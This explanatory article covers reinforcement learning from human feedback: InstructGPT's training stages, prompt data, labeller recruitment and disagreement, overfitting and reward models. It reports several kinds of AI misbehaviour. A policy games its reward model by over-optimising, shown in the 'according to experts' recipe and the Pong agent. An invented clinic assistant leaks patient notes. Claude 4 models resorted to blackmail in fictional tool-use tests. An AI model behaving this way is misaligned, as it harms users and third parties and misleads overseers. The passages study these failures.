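# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for instruction following, its data needs and its overfitting risks

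## What the method is for and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine learning model on people's judgements of its output. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that later attempts receive higher rewards. Often a program calculates the reward, such as the score in a video game. RLHF is meant for tasks where nobody knows how to write that program, but people can tell a good result from a bad one. Its best-known use is to turn a language model, which continues text, into an assistant that does what its user asks. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made the method famous in late 2022.

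Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from web pages, by training it to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the ones before it. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. A model can pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning from pretraining, because they all help it predict the next token. But pretraining does not specifically train it to fulfil requests. On the web, a question may be followed by an answer or, on a quiz page, by more questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

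*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shows how two models responded to a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, produced three more story requests in French, including one about a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. This is a reasonable guess at how a page of writing exercises would continue. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), wrote a story in which the lost and exhausted frog looks for a time machine.

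Ouyang and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate a point, but they did not select among the outputs. They also note that GPT-3 can do such tasks if the user words the prompt more carefully, so the model already had at least part of the ability, but its default behaviour was wrong. Making a model bigger does not necessarily fix this. OpenAI's labellers, the people it paid to write and compare answers, preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

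One remedy is to pay people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them, using the same prediction objective. This helps, and RLHF starts with it. But *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes three weaknesses of imitation. The objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym than the human writer did. It also pushes the model to copy the poor examples along with the good ones. Finally, a model in use continues from its own earlier words instead of a person's, so a small mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in its training.

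RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues ran it has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, labellers write example answers to a range of prompts and the pretrained model learns to imitate them. Next, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, labellers rank them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving each answer a score. Finally, the language model answers a further set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model replaces the labellers in this last stage, so no person has to read anything. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and use them for another round of training. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production systems rarely stop after one round.

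### From simulated robots to instructions

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings for years before anyone applied the idea to large language models. A reinforcement learning system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this by training a second network to predict the human's judgement and using its predictions as the reward. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The average choice took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave these more consistently than absolute scores.

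After 900 such choices, made in under an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper could do one backflip after another and land upright each time, though no one had written a formula for a backflip. On eight standard robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the system close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the system learned something on most of the seven games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert.

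*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) extended the procedure to text, using a version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Labellers saw four continuations of a passage and chose the best. For style, such as making a story more cheerful or more descriptive, 5,000 choices were enough for people to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summarising took 60,000 choices and went less well. The models became what the authors call "smart copiers", lifting whole sentences from the source and skipping the irrelevant opening. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers may also have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to the first three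 sentences of the article.

Stiennon and colleagues tried summarising again with larger models and worked much more closely with the labellers, who ended up agreeing with the researchers on 77% of comparisons. The models summarised Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained by imitation alone, the figure was 43%. The feedback models also wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters this explains about a third of the gap in preference between feedback and imitation.

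All of this work trained a model for one task at a time. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same procedure to the varied requests OpenAI's customers typed in, including story-writing, brainstorming, rewriting and answering questions. Labellers therefore had to work out what an unknown user wanted before they could judge which answer was better. Lambert quotes OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, in which the company said it trained the model using the InstructGPT method, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

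In 2026 RLHF is one of several training stages. Developers also use reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct, and on scores from another AI model, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes. The mix varies. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers skipped RLHF because a program could check every task, while *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that ends with RLHF. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers.

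### Policy, reward and data

In reinforcement learning a *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. For a language model the situation is the prompt, the action is the whole answer, and the policy is the model itself. The usual notation is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the policy $\pi$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Because the model writes one token at a time, this is a product of token probabilities:

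$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

Suppose a pretrained model, given the question about France, has a 60% chance of listing more questions and a 10% chance of naming Paris and stopping. Training the policy means changing its parameters to make naming Paris and stopping more likely and listing more questions less likely.

The *reward* is a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ together. In a video game the reward is a fixed part of the environment, whereas in RLHF it is the output of the reward model. It usually covers the complete answer, so a good opening paragraph gets no separate reward. The reward is only an estimate of how people would judge the answer, and training the policy on it can widen any gap between the estimate and their actual judgment.

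*Training data* are the examples used to set a model's parameters. Developers keep some examples back as *validation data*, to see how the model does on cases it has not trained on and to choose settings such as when to stop training. Stiennon and colleagues kept back about 5% of their 123,169 Reddit posts. Ouyang and colleagues split their prompts by customer, so that no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set. One customer's prompts are likely to resemble each other, so a random split would have put near-duplicates of training prompts in the validation and test sets.

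An *epoch* is one full pass through the training data. A model can learn more from the same examples over several epochs, but after too many it starts to fit the quirks of those examples, and its error on the validation data rises while its error on the training data keeps falling. This is overfitting in the textbook sense. Ziegler and colleagues trained their reward model for a single epoch to avoid it. Christiano and colleagues held back more than a third of their comparisons for validation and adjusted the training to keep the validation error between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training error.

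Data are *in distribution* if they come from the same kind of source as the training data, and *out of distribution* if they don't. For the summarising model of Stiennon and colleagues, a Reddit post from the 5% held out for validation is in distribution and a newspaper article is out of distribution. The model still summarised news nearly as well as the human-written references, without fine-tuning on news summaries. Results on the Reddit validation set could not have shown whether it would. The pretraining data of GPT-style models include plenty of news, so "out of distribution" here and below is relative to the fine-tuning data. The boundary is a matter of degree, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a new situation counts as a new kind.

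### Three failures that share a name

In discussions of RLHF, "overfitting" can refer to three things that go wrong in different places and call for different checks.

*Reward model overfitting* is overfitting in the usual sense, and it occurs in the second stage, when the reward model learns from the comparisons. For example, if only one prompt in the data is about gardening and the winning answer happens to mention tomatoes, the reward model can, after enough epochs, learn to get that comparison right by scoring mentions of tomatoes highly. It then favours an answer that mentions tomatoes even when the question is about roses. As the reward model overfits, it predicts held-out comparisons less accurately than it did earlier in training. The imitation stage can overfit in the same way, but Ouyang and colleagues found that people's ratings kept improving despite the overfitting there.

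*Over-optimisation* arises in the third stage, when the policy trains against the reward model. It can happen even if the reward model has memorised nothing. Suppose the reward model has learned that answers which name a source usually win, and this is true of the answers the labellers saw. When the policy adds "according to experts" in a few places, its score rises. After long training, the phrase appears in every sentence, even in a pancake recipe. The score is higher than ever, but any reader would call the recipe worse. Old held-out comparisons would not catch this because they include no answers like that recipe, so someone has to read the policy's current outputs.

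When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the agent changed. Ziegler and colleagues, and later the InstructGPT team, also used a KL penalty, a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

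*Scenario overfitting* occurs when the range of situations used at any stage of training is too narrow, and it shows up when the model meets a different kind of situation. For example, an assistant might learn over thousands of chats to decline when a user asks for a stranger's medical history. If a clinic then has it book appointments, with access to patient files and an email account, it might paste a patient's notes into a message to another clinic to speed up a booking. Nobody asked for a medical history, so the situation didn't resemble the chats. Even a flawless reward model would not be guaranteed to prevent this, because the reward applies only to the prompts used in training.

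The clinic is invented, but Anthropic has reported a failure of this type. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where the model acts through software tools. They mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat without tools. Training on scenarios very like the test lowered the measured rate but did not improve the model's results on a separate, broader behaviour audit.

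## Prompts and written demonstrations

All three stages of InstructGPT's training start from prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which situations the model can learn from. Few of OpenAI's existing GPT-3 customers typed instructions. They had learned to write text that GPT-3 would usefully continue. One illustrative prompt in the InstructGPT paper starts a numbered list of baby names with Alfred and Theo and leaves the third line blank. Ouyang and colleagues needed plain instructions, so they asked labellers to write the first ones.

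The labellers wrote three kinds of prompt. For *plain* prompts, they made up any task they liked, as long as the tasks varied. For *few-shot* prompts, they wrote an instruction and several solved examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and a set of tweets marked positive or negative. *User-based* prompts were based on uses people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models. To keep the applicants anonymous, a separate labeller first turned the applications into vague task descriptions.

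OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on answers to these prompts and released it as a beta in early 2021. Most of the later prompts came from customers using this model in the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. A notice there told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was harder to get there. The data therefore reflect people experimenting with a model more than the public using an app built on it. For most of the project, these people came from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's networks.

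### Keeping the test honest

The researchers dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 per user ID, and removed training prompts that contained personal information. They split the prompts by user ID to keep near-duplicates of training prompts out of the validation and test sets.

The duplicate check alone could not have kept similar prompts from appearing in both the training and test sets. A company might paste in 200 different customer reviews and end each prompt with the same request for a polite reply. The duplicate check would keep them all because their openings differ, and a random split might put 150 in the training set and 50 in the test set. The model could then do well on the 50 by having learned this company's format, so its score would be a poor measure of how well it would serve a new customer. Splitting by user puts all 200 in the same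 set. The paper's appendix describes the cap and the split as by organisation, which is stricter because colleagues can have separate IDs and similar prompts. The final test set had 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, so no single customer's habits could dominate it.

The test prompts come from different users than the training prompts, but they are the same kind of prompt because both sets of users are OpenAI customers using the Playground. This matters for the comparison with public datasets below.

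### Three sets of prompts

Each training stage had its own set of prompts:

| Training set | Used for | Written by labellers | From customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Comparisons | Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Prompts only | Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The roughly 13,000 demonstrations, which people often cite as evidence of how little data instruction following needs, must contain well under 13,000 distinct instructions, though the paper does not give the number. Labellers wrote 89% of the prompts, and many of these are not separate tasks. If a labeller wrote one instruction with ten solved tweets, the researchers made ten training examples from it, each asking for one tweet's label and showing the other nine as a guide. The lengths are consistent with this, since labeller-written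 prompts had a median of 324 tokens and their answers 18, compared with 67 and 39 for customer prompts.

The best-known breakdown of uses describes the comparison set, and the prompts for reinforcement learning had a similar mix. Generation, or writing something new such as a story or an advert, made up 45.6%. Open questions, which the model answers from its own knowledge, made up 12.4% and brainstorming 11.2%. Chat (8.4%), rewriting (6.6%) and summarising (4.2%) came next, and classification was only 3.5%. Over 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the real figure is 99% or more, because their language-identification program makes mistakes.

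### How supervised fine-tuning works

For each prompt in the demonstration set, one of OpenAI's labellers wrote the answer they thought the user wanted, or skipped the prompt if the task was too unclear. Some answers contained small mistakes. For example, one prompt included a news article in which weekly unemployment claims rose from 866,000 to 870,000, but the labeller's answer gave the first number as 860,000.

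The training program feeds GPT-3 a prompt $x$ followed by the labeller's answer $y$. It then calculates the loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicted each of the labeller's tokens from the prompt and the labeller's earlier words:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{k-1})$$

A token the model gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. Developers usually calculate the loss only on the answer's tokens, not the prompt's, as Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) note in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The program then works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next few examples.

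Each update to the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters, used eight examples, so one epoch took about 1,600 updates and the full run of 16 epochs about 25,000. The updates shrank during training to a tenth of their initial size. To guard against memorisation, the program also switched off a random fifth of certain signals inside the network at each step, a technique called dropout. The whole run used about 0.13% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

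### Why the loss rose while the answers improved

The model's loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after the first epoch, but Ouyang and colleagues kept training, and both the reward model's scores and people's ratings continued to improve, though they don't report by how much. They chose their final models by reward model score, which they had found to predict human preferences better than validation loss did.

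The two measures can disagree because validation loss depends on the probability the model gives to the exact words a labeller wrote, while a rater judges what the model itself writes. Suppose half the held-out labellers answer the question about France's capital with "Paris" and the other half with "The capital is Paris". After one epoch, a model might give the short answer a probability of 50%, the longer one 30%, and a useless list of further questions 20%. After 16 epochs, these might be 97%, 2% and 1%. The share of useful answers has risen from 80% to 99%, but the average loss has roughly doubled, from about 0.95 to 1.97, because the model now gives very little probability to the wording that half the labellers used.

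That example is invented, but some evidence supports the mechanism. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports that as models trained repeatedly on the same pretraining data, their validation loss rose while the gap between the probabilities they gave to right and wrong answers kept widening. It suggests overconfidence on some stretches of text as a plausible cause.

Kopiczko and colleagues found a more extreme case in models trained to imitate long worked solutions. With the number of updates fixed, 32 epochs on 1,600 examples gave an average accuracy of 39% on hard maths and science questions, against 17% for one epoch on 51,200 examples. Validation loss rose with the number of epochs, and the models became more certain of their predictions. Part of the gain came from models finishing more of their answers before hitting the length limit (89% after 32 epochs, against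 24% after one), since an unfinished solution has no final answer to mark. The researchers regard the rest of the gain as an open problem. Too much repetition hurt their smallest model, which did best at eight epochs and had lost more than half of that accuracy by 128.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) studied a situation closer to InstructGPT's in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Validation loss was lowest at around two epochs and rose up to the eighth, while an AI judge's scores on the task held steady or improved. However, the models got worse at following instructions in general. On IFEval, a test of explicit instructions such as word limits, one model trained on customer support fell from 0.73 at two epochs to 0.34 at eight. Raters who see only prompts like those in training could miss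 such a decline, which is a reason for caution about the InstructGPT result. The AI judge is also not fully independent, because the developers had refined the training examples until they passed its evaluation.

Validation loss is still a reasonable way to compare similar runs, but on its own it is a poor way to decide when to stop training. When O'Neill and colleagues kept the model, data and method fixed and varied only the learning rate and batch size, runs with a lower loss generally produced answers that were judged better. On coding problems, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) found that the epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best at producing a correct program within 100 attempts. But *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that success in a text game of household tasks could keep rising long after the loss had reached its lowest point, even on tasks harder than those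 in training.

The 16-epoch models served as the baseline for comparisons and did not go on to reinforcement learning, although the paper's main text can give that impression. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting models for reinforcement learning separately, for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in. They had tried one and two epochs with 0%, 10% and 50% pretraining data, and only the 10% mix stood out, though the final results did not seem sensitive to these choices.

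### Would public datasets have done as well?

Collecting prompts and paying people to answer them is expensive, but by 2021 researchers had already added plain-English instructions to many public language datasets. Two of the resulting collections, FLAN and T0, cover tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive or answering a question about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, nearly 80 times the number of demonstrations they had used for InstructGPT. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79%.

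These two figures reflect both the data and reinforcement learning, which only InstructGPT had received. The comparison with the 16-epoch baseline isolates the effect of the data better, because all three models had learned by imitation alone. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to that baseline 30% of the time and the T0 model 27% of the time. The paper calls this "slightly worse", which seems too mild. More public data would probably not have closed the gap, because the FLAN model's score on the researchers' reward model levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

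Ouyang and colleagues attribute the result to what the public datasets leave out. Dataset builders favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also say it is difficult for public datasets to match the variety of real users' requests.

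I find this explanation plausible, but the test favoured InstructGPT. The test prompts came from new customers, but through the same Playground that had supplied most of the training prompts. The team that judged the answers had also written the demonstrations and ranked the training comparisons.

The order reversed on a test drawn from public datasets. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (2022) collected 1,616 public language tasks and trained an 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, on part of the collection. On 119 English tasks excluded from its training, Tk-Instruct beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. This test was also biased, because Tk-Instruct had trained on other tasks from the same collection, and a good answer can score low on ROUGE-L if it is longer or phrased differently.

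*Self-Instruct* (2022) tested models on 252 new instructions, written to resemble user requests and not taken from the models' training data. People rated the answers. GPT-3 models trained on public task collections, including T0, did clearly worse than an early InstructGPT model. A GPT-3 model trained on instructions that GPT-3 itself had generated came close to InstructGPT. So InstructGPT's advantage over models trained on public datasets did not come only from OpenAI's choice of test prompts, at least for requests in the style of a user. However, most of that advantage could be achieved without training on real customers' prompts.

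## How people compare answers

Most of the answers that OpenAI's labellers ranked in the second stage came from models fine-tuned only with supervised learning, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

### A ranking task from start to finish

The labeller first read the prompt without being told what the text was for, and could skip it if it was too unclear or needed expertise they lacked.

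The labeller then rated the answers one at a time for overall quality, from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and answered yes-or-no questions about each. Some questions covered whether the answer attempted the wrong task, made things up, or obeyed limits in the prompt, such as a maximum length. Others covered sexual or violent content, insults to protected groups, harmful advice, and opinions or moral judgements. Ouyang and colleagues at first also asked whether the answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to guess how someone would use the text.

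Finally, the labeller ranked the four to nine answers from best to worst. The researchers encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

A ranking of $K$ answers contains

$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Suppose a labeller puts A first, B and C level, and D last. A beats the other three, and B and C each beat D, which makes five usable pairs. OpenAI discarded the tied pair.

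Ranking nine answers takes much less reading than comparing them two at a time, which would require labellers to read each answer eight times to get the same 36 pairs. The 33,207 training prompts gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. The reward model's training has to allow for the fact that pairs from the same prompt are not independent judgements, since a labeller who misreads one prompt can get all 36 of its pairs wrong.

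The researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the ratings and flags to evaluate finished models. Lambert describes this division as common practice. Rankings aren't affected by labellers using the rating scale differently, but they don't record how much better the preferred answer was. A summary preferred because it reads slightly better counts the same as one preferred because it avoids a dangerous error.

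### Who the labellers were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI kept the team small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with people doing the work full-time.

Candidates took a screening test with four parts. They flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers measured how often these choices matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers rated from 1 to 7. Finally, they listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked for this list because it wanted a team that could recognise such speech across many areas but could not legally hire by demographic group. The cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers treated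 these cut-offs as soft and made the final choice subjectively.

Nineteen labellers, fewer than half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey, so the results are at best a rough guide to the whole team. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, almost 90% had a university degree, and the gender split was nearly even. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of respondents, and Americans 17%. Ouyang and colleagues say their labellers mostly came from the United States or Southeast Asia, which fits these nationality figures only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. All 19 respondents said the instructions were clear, and 17 said the pay was fair.

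### What the instructions rewarded

The labellers' written instructions defined good answers as helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, labellers put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation. In that evaluation, a much more helpful answer could still win if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the task was not a high-stakes one, such as giving medical advice.

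Ouyang and colleagues say the evaluation rule reflects what they really cared about. They did not train on it because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. How much a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. Without training to refuse, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when a prompt told it to be as biased as possible.

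Smaller instructions to labellers may also affect a model's answers. The researchers told labellers to reward answers that expressed uncertainty. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict it. The researchers suspect that their instruction was partly responsible.

An experiment with a driving game supports the idea that instructions shape the preferences people express. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people chose between short routes. Some learned to judge a route by the points it collected, others by how good the driver's decisions were, and their choices moved towards the rule they had learned. Changing only the wording of the question sometimes had a similar effect. The two rules largely agree for single chat answers,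 so the size of the effect in chat is unknown.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who produced no training data and took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The unscreened group's higher agreement is surprising, and OpenAI offers no explanation for it. Neither figure is unusually low, given that the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' earlier summarising project agreed with each other 73% of the time.

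What does 72.6% imply about errors in the data? Suppose every pair has a right answer, there are no ties, and each labeller independently finds the right answer with probability $p$. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$$

This gives $p \approx 0.84$, so about one label in six would be wrong. But agreement would also be 72.6% if everyone agreed on 45% of pairs and flipped a coin on the rest, or if nobody made mistakes but 84% of labellers always preferred short answers and 16% always preferred long ones.

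The remedy depends on why labellers disagree. If they make random mistakes, taking the majority of three labels would cut the error rate from 16% to about 7%. If they are choosing at random, the two answers are tied and more labels will only confirm it. If they have different tastes, a majority vote discards the minority's preference while appearing to remove errors.

OpenAI could not tell these cases apart for most of its data, because it saved money by having only one contractor label most comparisons. This can still be a sensible use of a budget. Three labels on one prompt cost about as much as one label on each of three prompts, and random mistakes tend to cancel out when a reward model learns from thousands of rankings, although consistent differences between people do not.

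Datasets with several labels per comparison suggest that taste matters a great deal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two of them and found that annotators clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. In the samples of disagreements they read, more than 75% involved things like length, technical level or an ambiguous prompt. For example, annotators split between a 356-word and a 53-word answer to whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. Errors in the answers played a part in only 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other.

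People are also inconsistent in their own ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 at different times. Another person rated the harmfulness of two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor, which differed mainly in wording, at 100 and 0. In the harm ratings, less consistent people also tended to see less harm. Removing the least consistent people flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, so their inconsistency was not just random noise.

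Inconsistent rating is a serious problem for ratings of harm, but it probably affects InstructGPT's rankings less. The harm raters scored one item at a time on a 100-point scale, whereas OpenAI's labellers saw the answers side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

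### Whose preferences the model learns

Ouyang and colleagues report that the model learns the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influence the model through their prompts. A customer's interests may differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a company might want users to stay on its site as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what the users want.

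The researchers claim only that the method can align a model with a particular group for a particular application, not that any of these groups is the right source of preferences. They also think no single model can be trained to suit everyone.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, gives three possible reasons why labellers' choices should count. Labellers might be standing in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every answer themselves. They might be providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they might have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the first category, mainly because its researchers say they are aligning the model to their own preferences and chose labellers who agreed with them.

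On that reading, the screening test makes sense. Preferring candidates who agreed with its researchers would have been self-defeating if OpenAI had wanted to learn what the public thinks. Coyne does find some inconsistency. Labellers were told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. They may therefore have applied different standards, which could account for some of the disagreement.

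### The case for and against averaging

When labellers disagree, the simplest solution is to average their preferences, and there is a good mathematical argument for doing so. Comparisons reveal only the differences between the values a person puts on answers. If someone valued every answer 5 points more, they would make the same choices. Such a shift raises every answer's average equally, so the answer with the highest average stays the same. But it can change the result of a rule such as "choose the answer that is best for the least satisfied person", because someone else may now be the least satisfied. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that a weighted average is the only way of combining people's values that always avoids this problem.

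However, standard RLHF does not compute that average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers by how often they win, a voting rule called the Borda count, if data is unlimited and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. Their example is a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students.

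Suppose that, out of ten students, eight each gain 1 point of benefit from essay tips and nothing from grant information, while the other two each gain 10 points from grant information and nothing from the tips. The average benefit is 0.8 points for the tips and 2 points for the grant information. But the tips win 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them higher, and a policy trained to maximise that score will leave out the grant information.

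*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people choose more reliably when the difference in value is larger, so the data contain some information about how strongly they feel. Even so, suppose each person gives one comparison and would pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. For some populations, no method can then achieve more than about 40% of the best possible average satisfaction. RLHF's worst case can be far worse when training must also keep the policy close to its starting model. These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how often real users resemble them.

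Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related prompts, and trained seven models to be less toxic. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale when they kept every rating and by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, a difference too small to matter much. It fell by 0.158 when they used majority vote and by 0.039 when they used only answers on which all raters agreed.

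The last result partly reflects a smaller dataset, since raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers and requiring full agreement discards most of the data. The gap between averaging and majority vote is more informative. If two raters call an answer mildly toxic and a third calls it extremely toxic, an average can reflect the third rater's view, but a majority vote can't. The study trained its models without a separate reward model and used an AI model to score the results, so it is only indirect evidence about a pipeline like InstructGPT's.

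Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, even when trained on all the individual labels. Their alternative model, which predicts a range of scores for each answer, was better at identifying cases where annotators disagreed.

Whether to average labellers' judgements should depend on what they disagree about. Coyne argues that treating disagreement as noise is reasonable when labellers stand in for the designers or judge a factual matter, such as whether a medication dose is correct, but a mistake when the aim is to learn how a community's views vary, for example on what is offensive. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group.

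Either approach requires developers to collect several labels per prompt and record who gave them. Some newer datasets include several labels per prompt on a large scale. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes one in which at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Outsiders can rarely check whether companies do anything similar. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

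## The reward model

The reward model turns the labellers' rankings into a score for any answer, including answers that no labeller has seen.

### Building it from a language model

The last layer of a language model converts the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Ouyang and colleagues replaced this layer with one that has a single output. Lambert explains that the new layer usually uses the internal state at the last token of the answer, by which point the network has processed the whole text.

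The rest of the network keeps what it learned earlier, so the choice of starting model matters. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (*RewardBench 2*, 2025) trained reward models from several open language models. Those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family that is strong at maths, judged maths answers better than those built on Llama models ten times the size. The choice mattered less for OpenAI, which used a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public datasets for tasks such as question answering, mostly for historical reasons, and got similar results from plain GPT-3 and from the supervised model.

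Some developers now use generative reward models, which can still write text. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a recipe for training reasoning models, the reward model reads two answers, writes about their strengths and weaknesses, and then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower on benchmarks than those that output only a number, but the gap can be small. On Malik and colleagues' test, the best single-number model scored 84% and the best generative one 82%.

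### From scores to a loss

Labellers rank answers, but they don't supply the scores that the reward model has to produce. Training therefore needs a formula that turns scores into a prediction about rankings. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each answer $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and assumes that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

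An answer with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons out of four. To allow negative scores as well, the version used in RLHF sets $p_i = e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

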